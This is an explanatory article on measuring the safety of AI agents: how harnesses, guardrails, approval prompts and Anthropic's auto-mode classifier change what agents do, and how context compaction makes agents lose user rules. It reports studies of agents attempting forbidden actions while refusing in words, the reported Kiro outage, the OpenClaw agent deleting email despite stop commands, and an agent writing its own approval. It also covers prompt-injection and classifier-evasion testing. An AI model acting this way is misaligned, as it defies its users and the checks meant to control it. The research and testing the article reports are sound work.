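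This agrees with Uchibeke's payment experiment, where a silent check stopped forbidden transfers but barely changed how often the models requested payments. Neither test was fully independent, because Cartagena also publishes the software that did the blocking.

Cartagena and Teixeira found cases where a model refused in its written answer but still attempted the forbidden action. When its instructions encouraged it to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs, and in 211 of them it had also tried to carry out the forbidden action. A tester who read only its final answers would have counted all 266 as safe.

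*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) found this mismatch to be much rarer, with one case in 1,600 runs without a guardrail. The paper suggests that newer models may be more consistent, but that can't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-5.2. The studies also used different scenarios and scoring rules, either of which could matter more than the model.

A model can also appear safe because it does very little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden requests in 80% of runs with neutral instructions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it used no tools in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one tool request, all six models avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time. These figures are low partly because, in most of the fields, any use of a data tool counted as forbidden.

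In one run, Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it but decided to go ahead and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It then requested four secret passwords and keys. The software blocked the requests, but the runs without monitoring had no such controls, so the same requests would have succeeded. An agent that expects a safeguard to catch its mistakes may take less care.

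### How much the harness matters

A harness does not always make a model less safe. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compares six models from February 2026, alone and in three harnesses, using 60,112 scored answers. The questions tested for bias, false beliefs, agreement with a user's opinions and refusal of harmless requests. One harness let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and combined the results.

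| Model | Safe answers, model alone | Change with simple tools | Change with critic | Change with split questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
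| All | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

On average, the harness with simple tools and the one with a critic each scored within two percentage points of the model alone, while splitting the questions lowered the score by 7.3 points. The changes differed widely between models. On questions that tempted the model to agree with the user, splitting them lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

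Part of the 7.3-point drop comes from the test. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the harness that split them usually dropped the answer options before passing the parts on. When David Gringras, who ran the study, put the options back for a sample of questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. Users of that harness would still get the worse answers, but the drop doesn't necessarily mean the models had become more willing to do harm.

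These results don't contradict Yu and colleagues' findings, because Gringras's models had no forbidden action to take. Their only tools were a calculator, a notepad and a text search, and they used one in only about a quarter of the runs where tools were available. Gringras tested how a harness changes a model's answers, whereas the bank experiment tested what happens when a model becomes able to break a rule.

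Specialised harnesses can affect answers much more. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and inside five harnesses built for scientific work. They tried each request three times and counted it if any answer was harmful. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests alone and to 72% inside a harness called DrugAgent. Inside another harness, STELLA, the rate stayed at 2%.

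The newest model in the study, GPT-6 Luna, did no worse in any of the five harnesses than it did alone when the researchers asked directly. But when an automated attacker kept rewording each request in response to the model's answers, its failure rate rose from 2% alone to between 8% and 30% in the harnesses, an increase that a developer testing only direct requests would have missed.

For everyday computer tasks, the choice of model seems to affect safety far more than the harness does. *ShellBench* (2026) covers 53,100 runs, including some with current models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Differences between models accounted for 75.5% of the variation in safety failures, and differences between harnesses for 4.7%. The best and worst harnesses differed by only three percentage points on average.

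*HarnessRisk* (2026), by contrast, reports that changing the harness can alter the same model's rate of unsafe behaviour more than fourfold. Both findings can be true, because the average difference between harnesses can be small even if a few combinations of model and harness are very bad. A fourfold change may also be only a few percentage points if the initial rate is low. The average is somewhat useful to developers choosing a harness for many models, but those releasing one agent need the figure for their own model and harness.

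It is unclear whether the problem will shrink as models improve. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the harness affected the safety of stronger coding models more than that of weaker ones, because the weaker models often caused harm in every harness. But Lee and colleagues found that their newest model was the least affected when requests were direct.

An agent may cause less harm in a new harness simply because it does less work. In *Boiling the Frog* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex made unsafe changes to files in 23.1% of cases in one harness and 3.8% in another, where it also rarely made harmless changes. Testers need to check that an agent is still doing its job before they conclude that it is safer.

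### How much guardrails prevent

Verma and colleagues tested a guardrail that uses another model to assess each tool request before it runs, then allows the request, warns about it or blocks it. The fullest version also explains the problem and lets the agent revise its plan. Without a guardrail, the four models behaved safely in 89.4% of cases. With the fullest version, the rate rose only to 92.9%.

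| Model | Unsafe actions, no guardrail | Unsafe actions, fullest guardrail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.0% | 4.4% | 45% |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.8% | 14.0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.6% | 4.0% | 58% |
| All | 10.6% | 7.1% | 33% |

Because the guardrail has 33% coverage, a tester who saw only the 7.1% figure would underestimate the risk without the guardrail by a factor of just 1.5.

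Coverage varied by model, so testers can't safely apply one model's figure to another. Suppose a developer measured 58% coverage with Gemini and observed a 14.0% rate of unsafe actions with GPT-5.3 behind the same guardrail. The first formula would give an unassisted risk of 14.0% / 0.42, or about 33%, which is about twice the true figure of 16.8%. The figures for single models are also rough. They are consistent with 250 scored runs per model, which would mean that GPT-5.3's unsafe actions fell only from 42 to 35.

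Verma and colleagues tested their own product, which makes the modest result more believable. The guardrail did not reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, and none of the 31 revised plans replaced one unsafe action with another.

Guardrails can also make an agent worse. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model predicted the consequences of each action before the agent took it. In office tasks, blocking actions predicted to have bad consequences raised all four agents' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100, though one agent's task completion score fell by more than 8 points. When the agents received the predictions only as advice, two agents' scores fell. In household tasks, blocking increased the share of tasks completed safely for only one of the four agents.

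Some of the improvement remained even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions. The agents may have benefited from having to stop and reconsider, regardless of the warning's content. In that case, the guardrail was changing the agents' behaviour as well as blocking actions, and counting their attempts with the guardrail in place would not show how they behave without it.

### Unsafe runs that finish the job

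As with robots, finishing the task is weak evidence that an agent behaved safely. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses on office work. It adapted 76 ordinary tasks into 328 cases, each with a harmful instruction planted in a message, file, web page, tool or other source. For example, an agent might have to write a manual when one of the files contained an instruction to do something the user had not authorised.

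Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68%) showed at least one unsafe signal that the researchers had defined in advance. The agent completed its task in 4,344 (97%) of those runs but in only 86% of the others, so a user who checked the finished work would have rejected the unsafe runs less often than the rest. This may be partly because agents that give up early have fewer chances to do harm.

Every case contained a trap, so the 68% doesn't describe ordinary office work. The researchers' software also answered the harnesses' permission prompts automatically, with no person who might have refused. An unsafe signal could be either an attempted or a completed harmful action, so the total doesn't measure how often harm occurred.

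The overlap between finished and unsafe work is smaller in *ShellBench*, where 31% of the runs that failed a safety check passed every correctness test. A tester who checked only correctness would still have found nothing wrong in those 2,589 runs.

### Recording attempts and testing the complete agent

For each tool request, a useful log has to record what the agent asked for, whether the policy forbade it, whether a safeguard blocked it, and whether it took effect. With that information, readers of Yu and colleagues' paper could have checked the gap between 82% and 41% themselves.

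Testers should judge whether a request was forbidden without relying on whether the safeguard blocked it. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), one guard blocked 374 requests during harmless tasks, 322 of them for actions the agent was allowed to take. It later let 175 of these through, after the agent had completed a required step such as asking for confirmation. Counting every block as an attempted violation would have made the agents look far more dangerous than they were, as counting routine disengagements did for self-driving cars.

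A blocked attempt might also have caused no harm without the safeguard, because a forbidden transfer can fail for other reasons, such as an empty account. To use the formula that counts interventions, testers can count the runs with at least one blocked attempt and multiply by the share of those runs in which an attempt would have succeeded. If 40 of 1,000 runs contain a blocked attempt, and an attempt would have succeeded in three-quarters of those 40, the safeguard prevented harm in 3% of runs.

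The test also has to use the same model, instructions, tools and permissions as the released agent. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever any part of the agent changes, and also testing the model alone to show how much of the risk comes from the harness. Gringras advises checking that every call to the model includes the safety instructions, because a harness that splits up a task may leave them out.

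Testers can often run these tests without endangering anyone by connecting the complete agent to simulated tools. In Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, a forbidden transfer could go through without moving real money, so the researchers could remove the block and observe what the models did. This works best when the simulated tools respond as the real ones would and nothing the model sees indicates that the bank is fake.

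## Approval prompts in coding agents: Amazon's Kiro and Claude Code

Developers often give coding agents access to real files and servers, where a wrong command can destroy work or take a service offline. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt. Before the agent runs a command, its harness pauses and shows the command to the user, who allows or refuses it. If the user refuses, the agent has to try something else or stop.

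Unlike a fixed rule, an approval prompt works only if someone reads the command and understands what it will do, and users can turn it off. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, asks before running any shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) unless the user has listed it as trusted. According to AWS's *Privacy and security*, Kiro compares only the start of a command with this list. If a user trusts every command beginning with "npm", a tool for installing software packages, Kiro will also run, without asking, a command that begins with "npm" and then deletes a folder. A single asterisk on the list turns off the prompt for all commands.

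### The Kiro outage

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that an AWS system was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro make changes to it. The system was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Kiro had reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment" that the system ran in. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account and includes AWS's reply.

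By default, Kiro asks its user to approve commands, and a second person would normally also have had to approve such a change. The engineer didn't need that second approval, according to the Financial Times, and AWS gave the agent the same permissions as the engineer. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

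It is less clear what happened to Kiro's own approval prompt. The engineer may have approved the deletion, or may have told Kiro earlier to trust such commands. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was checking each command.

Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the story appeared. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. It also said no customers had asked about the interruption. The Financial Times had reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error'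 reflects common AI coding review gap*.

AWS has since trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. If a second approval was already the norm, the old requirement did not cover every case.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. A mistake in the permissions removed a safeguard, and the agent then reportedly did something the safeguard might have stopped. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But the harm from excessive permissions also depends on how often the person or agent holding them tries something destructive, and Amazon has not published that rate for Kiro or for its engineers. It said only that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

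Amazon also said in its defence that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default. That is broader than what AWS's own documentation describes. AWS's *Autopilot* says the default mode can change code without asking at each step, although shell commands still need approval. (Both documentation pages describe the product as it was after the outage, so the defaults in December may have differed.)

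Having a person make the final decision doesn't always prevent mistakes. In March 2026, Amazon disclosed that an engineer on its retail website had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let a user error spread too far. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them.

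### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people who keep having to click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving.

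The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a single command.

Users' settings are better evidence that prompts provide little protection. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, though some of these may have run on isolated machines, the only place Anthropic recommends switching them off. About half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python. A Python script can delete files or send data anywhere, so allowing Python is almost the same as allowing everything.

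### The study with 1,053 testers

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

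Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a classifier, a separate language model, reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier stopped 937 of the dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 143. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. The other combinations follow from these numbers:

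| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' coverage was therefore 13.6% and the classifier's 89.0%. If an agent attempted 1,000 such commands, these would take effect:

| Safeguard | Dangerous commands that take effect |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Tester who has already answered 50 or more prompts | about 950 |
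| Average tester | 864 |
| Classifier | 110 |
| Classifier and tester together | 104 |
| Perfect reviewer | 0 |

Adding a tester's review to the classifier would barely help. If the two had made their mistakes independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly allowed, but they refused only six. Those commands seem to have been harder for people to judge too.

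Testers also got worse during a session, as safety drivers do when a car seldom fails. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, so these later refusals may have been little better than random. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

Someone who argues that an agent is safe because a person approves every command may assume that the reviewer catches all dangerous commands, or 99% of them. At 99%, only 10 of the 1,000 commands would take effect, but the average tester would let through 86 times as many. Some people also switch the prompts off. If their sessions make up a quarter of the total and dangerous commands are equally common in them, prompts stop only about 10% of dangerous commands overall.

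Overestimating coverage can also make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose a developer tests an agent with human approval and observes 10 harmful commands per million. With 99% coverage, the first formula gives an unassisted risk of 1,000 per million. With the testers' actual coverage, it gives only 11.6, which is close to the observed rate because the reviewers caught so few harmful commands.

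The classifier is a stronger safeguard, so removing it would matter much more. At 89% coverage, the harm rate would rise about ninefold.

### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules about what to allow, refuse or ask about. It ignores rules that would let the agent run almost anything, such as a general permission to use Python.
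2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in its working folder without a check.
3. It sends almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness starts asking the user again.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the classifier reasons through the case before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%. But in a separate set of 52 real dangerous actions, adding the second check raised the share that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%.

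False alarms matter here because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% in the tester study. Anthropic's August post gives no new false-alarm rate, but it reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, included a block, so the classifier evidently doesn't block everything.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also withholds the results of commands, because a web page or file could contain text written to manipulate the classifier. A separate check scans those results before they reach the agent.

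This protection also makes some actions harder to check. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier has no way to determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has given the classifier some information back, such as whether there are any unsaved changes when the agent tries to run a command that would discard them.

The classifier also can't see what a program will do once it starts. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The tool does so, but also overwrites one of the project's source files. In another, a command that should update a database also deletes three of its tables. Auto mode allowed both, since each command was exactly what the user had asked for. (The test used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so Anthropic's own might have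 decided differently.)

A human reviewer shown the same prompt would probably have approved both commands too. *Shall We Approve?* proposes first running each command in an isolated copy of the system and showing the approver what changed. In the database example, the report of changes showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The trial run added about half a second per allowed command.

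### Why the miss rates range from 6% to 81%

Anthropic and outside researchers have published very different figures for the share of dangerous actions that auto mode allows.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic's tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic's real cases | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions that the classifier checked | 91 | 70% |
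| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81% |

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%, so the lower figure in the tester study doesn't show that the classifier improved. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

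In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well auto mode handles this kind of ambiguity. They wrote 128 requests with a clear aim but often vague limits, such as a request to cancel old jobs on a computer cluster where other people had jobs with similar names. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests, and the researchers compared each change with a list of what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised changes, or 81%.

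It never sent 51 of those 115 to the classifier, because they were edits to files in the project folder. For instance, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it could delete the job from a file instead. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can review and undo them later, but that doesn't help if another program acts on the file first.

These edits may inflate the miss rate. In the test, the cluster's list of jobs was represented by a file in the project folder. Many real clusters keep that list on a server, so editing a local file would not change it. But some companies control their servers through project files, and for them these edits would be real misses.

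File edits explain only a small part of the difference between 17% and 81%, since the classifier also allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it did check (70%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it checked (32%, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's ordinary traffic), so leniency alone doesn't explain its errors. It could not reliably identify which jobs or files the user meant, and the information it needed was often in results it doesn't receive.

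The command in Anthropic's tester study was easier to judge because it was clearly dangerous and, since it replaced an ordinary prompt, probably unlike anything the user had asked for. Ji and colleagues say their results are not directly comparable with the 17% and don't show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

To estimate the classifier's overall miss rate, a developer has to know what share of the dangerous commands the agent encounters will be ambiguous. If the classifier misses 11% of obvious dangerous commands and 70% of ambiguous ones, it misses about 23% overall when a fifth of them are ambiguous, and about 41% when half are.

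The stress test results contradict some of Anthropic's examples. Anthropic wrote in its earlier post that the classifier would block deleting code branches after a vague request and cancelling a job the user may not have meant. In the test, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised branch deletions and 17 of 32 unauthorised changes to jobs.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with no permission checks. Without checks, the agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely, compared with 32.8% in auto mode, a difference of about four tasks. With one run per request, that difference could easily be due to chance.

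The results describe the software as it was in April 2026. Anthropic has since added rules against actions such as running commands on a shared cluster that affect more than the user specified. Its September documentation still exempts most edits in the working folder.

The 81% can't be compared with the testers' 86% either, because Ji and colleagues didn't test human reviewers. A developer who knows which jobs are theirs might do much better than the classifier on these requests, even after doing much worse on the obvious ones.

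### Do paid testers behave like developers at work?

The testers had less reason to be careful than working developers, because the code wasn't theirs and deleting a database in a test environment would not have harmed them. They may also have wanted to finish quickly. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and they had not spent months clicking through the same prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only a few, the results depend heavily on which ones it chose.

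Anthropic has some evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate with manual approval was 2.6 times as high, a smaller gap than in the test, where the testers let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier.

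If dangerous commands were equally common in both groups of sessions, and the classifier missed 11% of them, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that working developers miss about 29%. This figure is too rough to use as an estimate because users chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may have preferred manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The flagged sessions are also an unusual sample, but they give some reason to think that developers at work are more careful than the testers were.

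Other evidence suggests that many developers don't check everything at work. TechTarget reports on a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells software for checking code. In the survey, 96% said they didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to their project. But checking code is a different task from approving a command, and it usually takes longer.

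A company could get a better answer by repeating the tester study with its own staff. It would occasionally change a prompt's text during normal work, make sure nothing dangerous could run, and record who refused. Developers would have to know this might happen, which could make them more attentive, but the company could keep doing it as long as it relied on their approval.

### Anthropic's interest in the result

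Anthropic was assessing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer the classifier. Agents that don't stop to ask can work for longer, and Anthropic reported that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It published that figure and the assessment results in a post arguing for making auto mode the default on several plans. By November, interactive terminal sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

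Outside companies ran some of the tests, though Anthropic arranged them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it. Across attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic and others it had kept secret, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improved classifier caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to cases Anthropic had seen.

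Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text on a web page or in a file to take over the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the newest Claude models with permission checks switched off. Because auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent, the test is very weak evidence about the classifier, though it is good evidence about the models. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents that year, welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation.

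Anthropic also disclosed the 17% miss rate, which it called "the honest number", and acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

That advice is compatible with the company's finding that people miss 86% of dangerous commands. The testers did best when they had seen few prompts, and users reject plans far more often than individual commands. A person who approves only a few important changes a week may pay much closer attention than one who answers hundreds of prompts a day. If so, AWS's peer review for production access could work much better than the testers' results suggest, provided that reviewers don't also have to approve routine work.

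## An email agent that lost its instruction to ask first

Software enforces the approval prompts in Kiro and Claude Code, but a user can also tell an agent to ask first. That safeguard is a sentence in the text the model reads, so it works only while the sentence is there and the model follows it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and had access to her email. She asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. In her real inbox, the agent started deleting messages without asking.

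Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation, in which the agent was running commands to trash old mail and had labelled one of them "Nuclear option". Yue wrote "Do not do that" from her phone at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and ended its processes. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

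Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. This is her own account. She did not post the summary the agent was working from, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on a single news article about her posts.

Some details suggest other possible causes. Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed something. When she asked afterwards whether the agent remembered her rule, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That is weak evidence that the rule was still in the agent's context, because her question repeated it. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her messages to stop, which were new. Perhaps OpenClaw did not pass them to the model until a series of commands had finished.

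### How compaction works

A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) at a time. This limit is its context window. Long tasks can exceed it, so the harness shortens the record:

1. The conversation grows as the agent works. If the agent lists 25 emails, for example, their text becomes part of it.
2. When the conversation gets close to the limit, the harness has a model summarise the older part.
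3. The harness replaces the older messages with the summary, and often keeps the most recent messages unchanged.
4. The agent continues from the summary and the recent messages.

According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, OpenClaw keeps the full conversation on disk and reminds the agent to save important notes before compaction. But the model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

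In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several models summarise conversations of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the conversations, and hardly longer than summaries of 10,000-token conversations. As a conversation grows, more material has to fit into the same few hundred words, which leaves less room for a one-line rule from the beginning.

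### Rebuilding the inbox

Wang and colleagues also tested Yue's explanation directly. They filled a simulated mailbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked an agent to suggest which ones to delete. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The request included the words "don't act until I tell you to", but no software prevented the agent from using its delete tool. The harness compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going and never approved a deletion.

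The researchers ran the task up to the point of compaction 20 times, then continued each run five times, each time with a different phrase, such as "Continue", for 100 sessions in total. The agent deleted no email before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted email in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the rule was missing from the summary.

The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in two of those 25 sessions (8%), and in 28 of the 75 where the summary left the rule out (37%). These figures are less precise than they look, because the sessions share only 20 summaries, five of which contained the rule. The agent deleted no email before compaction, but that result also comes from only 20 separate runs, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 15%.

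When the scripted user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote text resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails.

The loss of the rule therefore doesn't explain every deletion. A summary can also change the task. In one session, the request to suggest deletions turned into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam, which the agent may follow despite a reminder to ask first. The agent had also read more of the mailbox by then, so it might have become more likely to act even without compaction.

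### Is the missing rule the cause?

Chen (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Governance Decay*. Each test conversation began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and continued with harmless work. It ended with a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. Chen tested nine rules on seven models and used a program to check what each agent finally did.

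| What the agent could see | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| A conversation that never contained the rule | 47% |
| The whole conversation, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary, after one compaction | 30% |

In this test, the rule's coverage was 100% while it was visible and about 36% (1 − 30/47) after one compaction. Violation rates ranged from zero with GLM-5.1 to 59% with DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

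Agents never broke a rule that had survived in the summary, but they broke 38% of those that the summary had dropped. (These figures include runs in which Chen had planted text that made the loss more likely.) This is still only a correlation, since a summary that drops a rule may be worse in other ways too. Chen therefore ran three controls with GLM-5.1:

- With an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens that included the rule, it never broke the rule.
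- With a summary that left out the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs.
- With the same summary and the rule put back, it never did.

The first control shows that a 5,900-token conversation doesn't cause violations by itself. But the inbox experiment had 100,000 tokens, and much longer conversations might weaken a rule even when it is still there. The other two controls are stronger evidence, because the summaries differed only in the rule.

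Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the agent broke a rule, with 15 runs for each combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM rarely broke the rules after compaction when it wrote its own summaries, mainly because those summaries kept the rules. With DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules in about half of the runs. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries may therefore weaken a safeguard without changing the agent. Chen overstates the finding by concluding that the failures depend on the summariser and not on the agent. With DeepSeek's summaries, the failure rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model was the agent.

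The 30% figure also depends on Chen's settings, which forced the summaries to be very short. When Chen cut the length limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

### Local rules and learned norms

Five of Chen's nine rules were local ones that a model couldn't guess, such as writing emails only in English or spending no more than $100. Compaction raised the violation rate for these by 50 percentage points. The other four covered things that models learn in training not to do, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Their violation rate rose by only six points. Compaction can delete a rule from the conversation without changing what the model learned in training.

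An agent can therefore do well in a safety test full of obviously harmful requests and still lose its user's own rules. Yue's rule was vulnerable in this way because deleting old email is normal for an email agent, and only her instruction made it wrong.

### What summaries leave out in real sessions

Chen wrote both the rules and the requests that would break them. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 recorded sessions of real users working with coding agents. They used a language model to find 269 instructions that still applied when compaction happened and to check whether the next summary kept them.

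| Type of instruction | Lost in the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review between phases | 36% |
| What to leave alone | 37% |
| All, including other types | 19% |

A second model from another company judged the same summaries more strictly and put the total loss at 24.5%. It also found that instructions about what to build survived best.

Benchmarks for coding agents can easily miss this loss. Salle and colleagues ran agents on three benchmarks with tasks lasting several hours, and varied how early the harness compacted the conversation. This made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The goal of a benchmark task is fixed at the start, and no user adds instructions later. The agent also saves its work in files, which it can reread to recover most of what a summary leaves out. But an instruction to ask before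 changing a database might not be in any of those files, and an agent that ignored it could still produce a program that passes every test.

In one of the benchmarks, agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two, even though the model had instructions from the harness to include lasting constraints. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule seldom returns. The results varied widely by model, with GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out an average of 2.7 rules, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

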